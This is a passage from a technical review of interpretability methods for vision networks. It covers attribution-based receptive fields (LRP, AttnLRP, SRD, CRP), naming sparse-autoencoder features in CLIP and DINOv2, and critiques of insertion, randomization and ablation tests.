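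Transformers also use a positional encoding to represent where each patch belongs in the image. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore this encoding and so fail to conserve relevance. If a unit responds partly to a patch's position, a map of the patches alone can't account for its whole activation.

### From many channel scores to one score per patch

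AttnLRP scores channels, while an iERF needs a single number for each pixel or patch. Kim, Han and Kwak show that the way the scores are combined can reverse a ranking. In their example, one source has scores of 1 and −1 for two channels, and another has 0.4 for both. The last row of the table gives the rule they use for transformers.

| Way of combining the scores | Source with (1, −1) | Source with (0.4, 0.4) |
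|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0 | 0.8 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2 | 0.8 |
| Sum of positive values | 1 | 0.8 |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 1.41 | 0.57 |

The plain sum ranks the second source higher, and the other three rank the first higher. The plain sum preserves the total, so it suits readers who want shares of an activation. The square root of the sum of squares discards the signs, so a patch that strongly suppresses a unit can look as important as one that strongly excites it. This is a drawback in a map meant to show what made the unit respond.

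This choice is built into SRD's sharing ratio, although Kim, Han and Kwak argue that SRD avoids it by working with vectors from the start. In the example with (3, 4), A supplies all of the first channel and none of the second, so its shares are 1 and 0. Averaging these shares with the squared activations, 9 and 16, as weights gives 9/25 = 0.36, which is A's sharing ratio. Whenever no channel of v is zero, the sharing ratio is the average of the shares that the original LRP rule would give for each channel, weighted by the squared activations. This is a sensible way to describe the whole vector, but it is one of several possible choices.

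### Tests of the resulting class maps

Han and colleagues evaluated SRD mainly on maps for class labels. To make one, they add up the fields at the last convolutional layer, each weighted by how much its position supports the label. They take these weights from Grad-CAM, subtract the average over all labels and set negative results to zero. The label affects the map only through these weights, so switching from "cat" to "dog" can make a whole field brighter or darker but can't change the detail within it.

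They compared SRD with 13 other methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 752 images from ImageNet-S50, which includes object outlines. The table shows some of the results for VGG-16. Localization is the share of positive scores inside the object. Fidelity is a form of faithfulness correlation in which they set 200 random pixels to zero. Stability measures how much a map changes when the image contains slight noise, so lower values are better. LayerCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that also works in earlier layers.

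| Method | Map width | Localization | Fidelity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 224 | 0.394 | 0.093 | 0.181 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 224 | 0.480 | 0.022 | 0.100 |
| LRP with the z⁺ rule | 224 | 0.456 | 0.098 | 0.182 |
| Grad-CAM | 7 | 0.431 | 0.175 | 0.583 |
| LayerCAM | 28 | 0.435 | 0.199 | 0.423 |
| SRD | 7 | 0.424 | 0.179 | 0.595 |
| SRD | 28 | 0.566 | 0.206 | 0.406 |
| SRD | 224 | 0.561 | 0.069 | 0.099 |

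SRD had the highest fidelity on both networks only at a width of 28, where it led LayerCAM by 0.007 on each. At full resolution, where SRD shows the most detail, its fidelity was 0.069 on VGG-16 and 0.082 on ResNet-50, and several other methods did better. The 200 pixels are only 0.4% of the image, and a similar test with 224 pixels couldn't distinguish the methods in the transformer benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues.

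Stability is weak evidence of faithfulness here, because Guided Backpropagation is almost exactly as stable as SRD on VGG-16 even though its maps hardly depend on the higher layers.

Most of SRD's lead over Guided Backpropagation in localization comes from how it weights the fields rather than from the fields themselves. When Kim, Han and Kwak later tried the Grad-CAM weights without subtracting the average or removing negative values, localization at full resolution fell from 0.561 to 0.490 on VGG-16 and from 0.576 to 0.507 on ResNet-50. Guided Backpropagation had scored 0.480 and 0.498 without these refinements.

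Han and colleagues also ran the manipulation attack of Dombrowski and colleagues on VGG-16, using 100 pairs of ImageNet images. They limited the change to 8 brightness levels per pixel and compared SRD with five other methods that produce full-resolution maps. The SRD maps stayed the most similar to the originals, by both SSIM and ordinary correlation. The researchers set all the weights in the last step to 1 so that Grad-CAM could not affect the result. This tests the fields more directly, but it does not show how well the class maps, which use those weights, would resist the same attack.

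All these results come from the developers of SRD, and the 2026 paper repeats the 2024 benchmark figures instead of running a new comparison. The results also concern sums of many fields. On ResNet-50, a class map combines the fields of 49 positions, so it can cover the right object even if some of those fields are wrong. A more direct test of a single field is an insertion test that tracks the unit's activation instead of the label's score.

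## Labeling units by their receptive fields, and how far the labels are tested

Researchers compute a unit's receptive field mainly to label the unit. If the maps mark a bird's bill in one photograph after another, "bill" is a reasonable label, and researchers can then use it as part of an explanation of how the network recognizes juncos. But the label is also a prediction about how the unit will respond to images that nobody has looked at yet.

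### Naming a unit from where it fires

Researchers usually label a unit without using an attribution method. They run many images through the network, collect those that activate the unit most, mark the most active patches and look for what those patches have in common. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) named sparse autoencoder (SAE) features this way in two vision transformers, CLIP (which learns from images paired with captions) and DINOv2 (which learns from images alone). One CLIP feature, which they named "Brazil", fired on Rio de Janeiro's cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the paving pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag.

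When they looked for a counterpart in DINOv2, they found a feature that also fired on Brazilian images, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps. A wrong label can therefore seem correct if researchers test it only on a few images chosen to fit it.

The practice also assumes that a unit fires close to whatever made it fire, which may not be true in a transformer. Each position in a layer holds a vector called a token, which starts out as a description of one patch. Attention then adds a weighted average of values from all the patches. Suppose only a patch showing pills has a value in the direction that a feature reads, and this value is 10. If the token for a nearby patch of floor gives the pill patch 90% of its attention, it gains 9 in that direction, while the pill patch's own token gains 2 if it gives itself 20%. The feature then fires more than four times as strongly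 on the floor, so a researcher who looks at the most active patch will see floor.

### Tracing a feature back before naming it

In 2025, Han and colleagues proposed tracing the activation back to the image first. They used the image encoder of CLIP in a version called ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers and divides images into patches 14 pixels wide. For each layer, they trained an SAE on 500 million patches from ImageNet. Naming a feature then takes four steps:

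1. Find the images that activate the feature most, and the most active token in each.
2. Treat the feature's activation at that token as the output to explain.
3. Pass relevance back through the SAE's encoder and the transformer with AttnLRP, which gives every patch a score.
4. Look at the high-scoring patches in several images and choose a name.

The feature they call "Despair" fires most strongly on a patch of floor in the background of one photograph, while the attribution map marks spilled pills. They report that the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, but an attribution map can't establish that both are needed. For example, the minimum of two inputs is high only when both are high, yet Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the smaller one. Testing whether "Despair" needs both the pills and the face would require covering each separately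 and recording the activation.

In 2026, Kim and colleagues described a feature in layer 22 whose most active patches seemed arbitrary. They named it "Three" because its maps marked three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. For a feature in layer 20, the most active patches showed scenes with armored knights, and the maps marked the armor specifically.

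Such maps are most useful for the class token, an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch and collects information from the whole image. A feature that fires on this token has no most active patch, so the usual practice can only show which images activate the feature most strongly. For one class-token feature, the maps marked green regions all over the scene, and Kim and colleagues named it "Green image".

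The maps narrow down the possible names, but each of these four features still has a second plausible name. Testing each feature on a few new images could show which name fits better.

| Name | What the maps mark | Another possible name | Images that could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Despair | Spilled pills | Medicine | Unhappy people without pills, pills without people |
| Three | Groups of three, the digit 3 | Small numbers | Two or four dogs, the digits 2 and 4 |
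| Knight armor | Metallic texture and structure | Shiny metal | Cutlery, cars |
| Green image | Green regions | Plants | Green walls, autumn leaves |

The digit on the ball is the best evidence for "Three", because a feature that responded only to groups of objects would ignore it.

### What the insertion tests measured

Both papers support their maps with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image, adds patches in the order the map ranks them, and tracks the feature's activation. For comparison, the researchers also added patches in order of the feature's activation at each patch. Using the maps generally restored the activation faster, and it helped a little even for features that activate in the same place as their cause. Of the four attribution methods they tried, AttnLRP did best and Integrated Gradients came close. The other two were the plain gradient and KernelSHAP, which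 estimates Shapley values from random subsets of patches.

This is good evidence against ranking patches by activation, but that ranking is a weak baseline. For a feature like "Despair", it ranks a piece of floor first. A harder comparison would use a different feature's map for the same image. If that map recovered the activation almost as quickly, both maps might just be marking the main object.

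Kim and colleagues describe the test as a proxy for sufficiency, meaning that the inserted patches are enough to activate the feature. A deletion test would check whether they are also necessary. Neither test uses the feature's name, so calling the feature "Despair" or "Medicine" doesn't change the order of the patches or the score.

In 2026 the researchers also chose more cautious names for the test and the method, changing "causality evaluation" to "faithfulness evaluation" and "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation". Adding patches to a blank image is a real intervention, but it shows what the patches can cause there, which may differ from what they caused in the photograph.

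Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand to find out how often activation points to the wrong place. They flagged a feature as non-local if its most active patches did not match its map. Such features were rare before layer 9, and those few fired only on the class token. Their share then rose to a peak of about 14% at layer 22.

This figure comes from a sample of 100 features, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 9 to 22%. These were the first 100 features, which may be untypical because the researchers trained Matryoshka SAEs. Such SAEs arrange features in nested groups, and the first group has to reconstruct the activations by itself, which favors broad features. Also, if AttnLRP misplaces the cause, a local feature is wrongly counted as non-local. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their judgments were subjective. Taken at face value, about 86%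 of the features they checked in layer 22 fire where the evidence is, so naming features by their most active patches is misleading less often than the "Despair" example suggests.

### Names from similar vectors

For convolutional networks, the same research group names whole vectors instead of single units. In an appendix to their 2024 paper on sharing ratio decomposition (SRD), Han and colleagues took one pointwise feature vector (PFV), the activations of all channels at one position, and found the three most similar PFVs from other photographs. They named the vector "fluffy bird head" based on the receptive fields of these neighbors. They then used the sharing ratios to trace the vector to parts in an earlier layer, such as "beak" and "small animal head".

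In *Decompose the Model*, Kim, Han and colleagues (2024) extended this to a whole dataset. They took one PFV from each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs, favoring positions that contributed to the output so that sky and grass would not dominate. They then clustered the vectors and used the center of each cluster as a "concept vector". To name each concept vector, they looked at the ten nearest vectors and their fields.

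A single example isn't enough to identify a concept. For one concept that ResNet-50 used for a photograph of a junco, the nearest example was a girl's head, which seems unrelated to juncos. The ten examples together showed round heads of many kinds, and the researchers named the concept "Round head". Another concept had a folded arm as its nearest example and turned out to be "Rounded cone". But the ten examples all lie close to the center of a cluster, so they don't show whether the name still fits vectors that resemble the concept only moderately.

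Names are also of little use if the named directions describe the layer badly. Kim and colleagues (2026) measured reconstruction error in eight layers of ResNet-50, relative to the length of the original vectors. A reconstruction of all zeros would have an error of 1, but their SAEs had errors between 1.25 and 1.90 in six of the eight layers. In the same layers, the clusters had errors between 0.37 and 0.69, and the researchers chose clusters for their further work on this network. These SAEs are not the ones they trained on CLIP, but the errors are a reason for caution, because an SAE feature can have coherent example images even if the SAE as a whole misrepresents the layer.

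### Choosing examples by relevance

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) starts from the network's prediction instead of the unit's activation. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) passes relevance back from a logit such as "dog", as LRP does, but at a chosen layer it keeps only one channel's relevance and sets the rest to zero. The resulting pixel scores are the part of the LRP map that passed through this channel, and they sum to the channel's contribution to the prediction.

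In a photograph of a northern flicker, a spotted woodpecker, the ordinary LRP map marked mainly the head. CRP divided the prediction among several channels. The researchers named two of them "red spot" and "black eyes" and located both at the head, but the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of the plumage. The "red spot" channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that the names reflect their subjective reading of the example images.

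They also choose these example images by how relevant the channel is to a prediction, rather than by how strongly it activates. Under the original LRP rule, a channel's relevance in a ReLU network is its activation times the gradient of the logit. Suppose a channel has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0 in one photograph, and an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5 in another. Its relevance is 0 in the first and 2 in the second. Ranking by relevance therefore selects the second photograph, whereas ranking by activation would select the first, in which the channel has no influence on the prediction. The same channel can have different examples for different labels, since the network may use "black eyes" for cats and dogs as well as woodpeckers.

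Kim and colleagues object that CRP depends on the logit and gives a fragmented, class-by-class picture. This is a drawback for learning what makes a unit fire, but it is necessary for learning how the network uses the unit.

CRP inherits the weaknesses of LRP, just as an iERF inherits those of the attribution method used to compute it. For example, if the LRP rule passes back only positive relevance, maps from different starting points converge as the relevance moves toward the input. Two channels in a high layer could then have nearly the same map, and a researcher might give them the same label.

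### How to randomize a unit

The weight randomization test would reveal this kind of failure. The three papers that develop iERFs, from 2024, 2025 and 2026, don't report one, even in their appendices. Since the layers above a unit can't affect it, the cascade would have to start at the unit instead of the logits and move down:

1. Choose a token at which the feature is active and compute the feature's map.
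2. Replace the feature's own weights with random ones and compute the map again. For an SAE feature, these weights are one row of the encoder.
3. Randomize the transformer layer that feeds the SAE, then the one below it, and so on down to the first, with a new map at each step.
4. Compare every map with the original. The similarity between the maps of unrelated features can serve as a reference.

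Step 2 is the counterpart of randomizing a classifier's last layer. It keeps the token the same and changes only what the feature reads from it. If the map hardly changes, the map shows where the token's contents came from in general and can't justify a label for one feature. SRD would fail this step for a single channel by design, because it gives every channel at a position the same field. The result for AttnLRP is hard to predict.

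A feature with random weights may be inactive, leaving no activation to explain. The experimenter could then explain the weighted sum before the ReLU instead. A simpler check, which needs no random weights, is to compare the maps of two different features that are active at the same token. If the maps are nearly identical, they can't justify giving the features different names.

### Clear labels from random networks

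Researchers can also apply a randomization test to the labels. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, citing Adebayo and colleagues as their precedent. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance.

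Another language model then read text that strongly activated a feature and wrote a description of it. To score the description, the researchers marked words in further passages and asked the model which marks were correct for this feature. They did this for 100 features per SAE. In the largest model they tested, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained network, but in the smallest models they scored lower. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random representation every time it appeared. Scores fell to near chance, so the scoring can detect features that have no consistent meaning.

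The descriptions from the random networks were correct but described simpler things. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. Entropy is 0 if a feature fires on only one word and log 8, or about 2.1, if it fires equally on eight. It rose in the later layers of the trained networks but tended to stay low in the random ones, because most of their features responded to one or a few particular words. Such a feature is easy to describe correctly, but the description reflects the text rather than anything the network has learned.

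Something similar could happen with images. A random vision transformer probably preserves much of the color in each patch, so an SAE trained on it might well contain a feature that anyone would label "Green image". That label can't count as evidence of learning without a comparison to a random network. A feature labeled "Three" is much less likely to come from random weights. It is uncertain how far the language result applies to vision, because words recur in exactly the same form, while image patches almost never do. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess games in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

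*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with encoders and decoders frozen at random values. As Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues summarize the results in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), these SAEs performed about as well as fully trained ones at editing a model's behavior and at detecting concepts from a few features. Good results on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned the network's own features.

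### What the network does with a unit

Even if a feature fires because of blue feathers, the network may not use it to identify the bird. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a car, the strongest channel responded to text while the classifier relied on the wheel. An iERF depends on the layers below the feature and on the SAE's encoder, but the feature's effect on the output depends on the decoder and the layers above. Measuring this effect requires changing the feature and observing the output.

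Stevens and colleagues did this with CLIP and DINOv2. They changed one feature's activation from z to z′, decoded the result and added back the part of the original vector that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If x is the original vector and d is the feature's direction in the decoder, the new vector is

x′ = x − (z − z′)d.

Setting z′ to 0 removes the feature and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. In a photograph of a blue jay, they selected the wing, and the example images for its strongest feature suggested "blue feathers". When they suppressed this feature, the output of a classifier on top of CLIP changed from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. In DINOv2, they suppressed a "sand" feature in every patch of a beach scene. A segmentation layer then labeled the former sand as "earth, ground" or "water", and the labels of the other patches hardly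 changed.

Unlike the insertion tests, these experiments test the names. If a feature represents blue feathers, suppressing it should move the prediction to a bird that isn't blue, and the experiment could have shown otherwise. However, the evidence is mostly selected examples. It would be much stronger with figures for how often the prediction changes as expected, and how often suppressing another, equally active feature has the same effect.

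Hoang and colleagues used such controls in Gemma-2-2B, a language model. In one task, each prompt assigned labels to sets of arbitrary words, and the model had to find the right set and give its label. When the researchers removed nine features that were active in nearly all examples of the task, accuracy fell from 100% to 18.4%. Accuracy averaged 93.6% when they removed nine other features with similar activity, so the selected features clearly mattered for the task.

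Yet removing the same feature rarely had the same effect in different prompts. For each feature, Hoang and colleagues recorded how its removal changed all the logits, then compared the direction of this change across up to 64 prompts. They selected 239 features from four tasks that required following patterns or rules in the prompt, counting a feature once for each task it was selected from. The direction was consistent for only three of them. The proportion was even lower for features connected with facts, such as which country a city is in, at 25 of the 10,632 with enough data (0.2%).

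These counts depend on the researchers' thresholds, but they have a plausible explanation. A feature that helps the model copy a word raises the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the output differs even though its role is the same. If vision features behave similarly, suppressing "blue feathers" might change the network's prediction from blue jay to nutcracker in one photograph and have a quite different effect on a photograph of a kingfisher. One photograph can't show what the network generally uses the feature for.

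In their 2026 paper, Kim and colleagues tested how concepts in one layer of ResNet-50 contribute to those in a later layer. They estimated how important each earlier concept was to a chosen later one, removed the earlier concepts in order of importance, and recorded how closely the later layer still matched the chosen concept. Across 100 images, the match declined fastest when they ranked the concepts by Integrated Gradients. This experiment intervenes on the network, but it uses the clusters from ResNet-50, not the SAE features from CLIP. A similar experiment could test the "Three" feature. Since CLIP matches images with captions, removing the feature should make a photograph of three dogs match "three dogs" less well, with little change in how well it matches "dogs".
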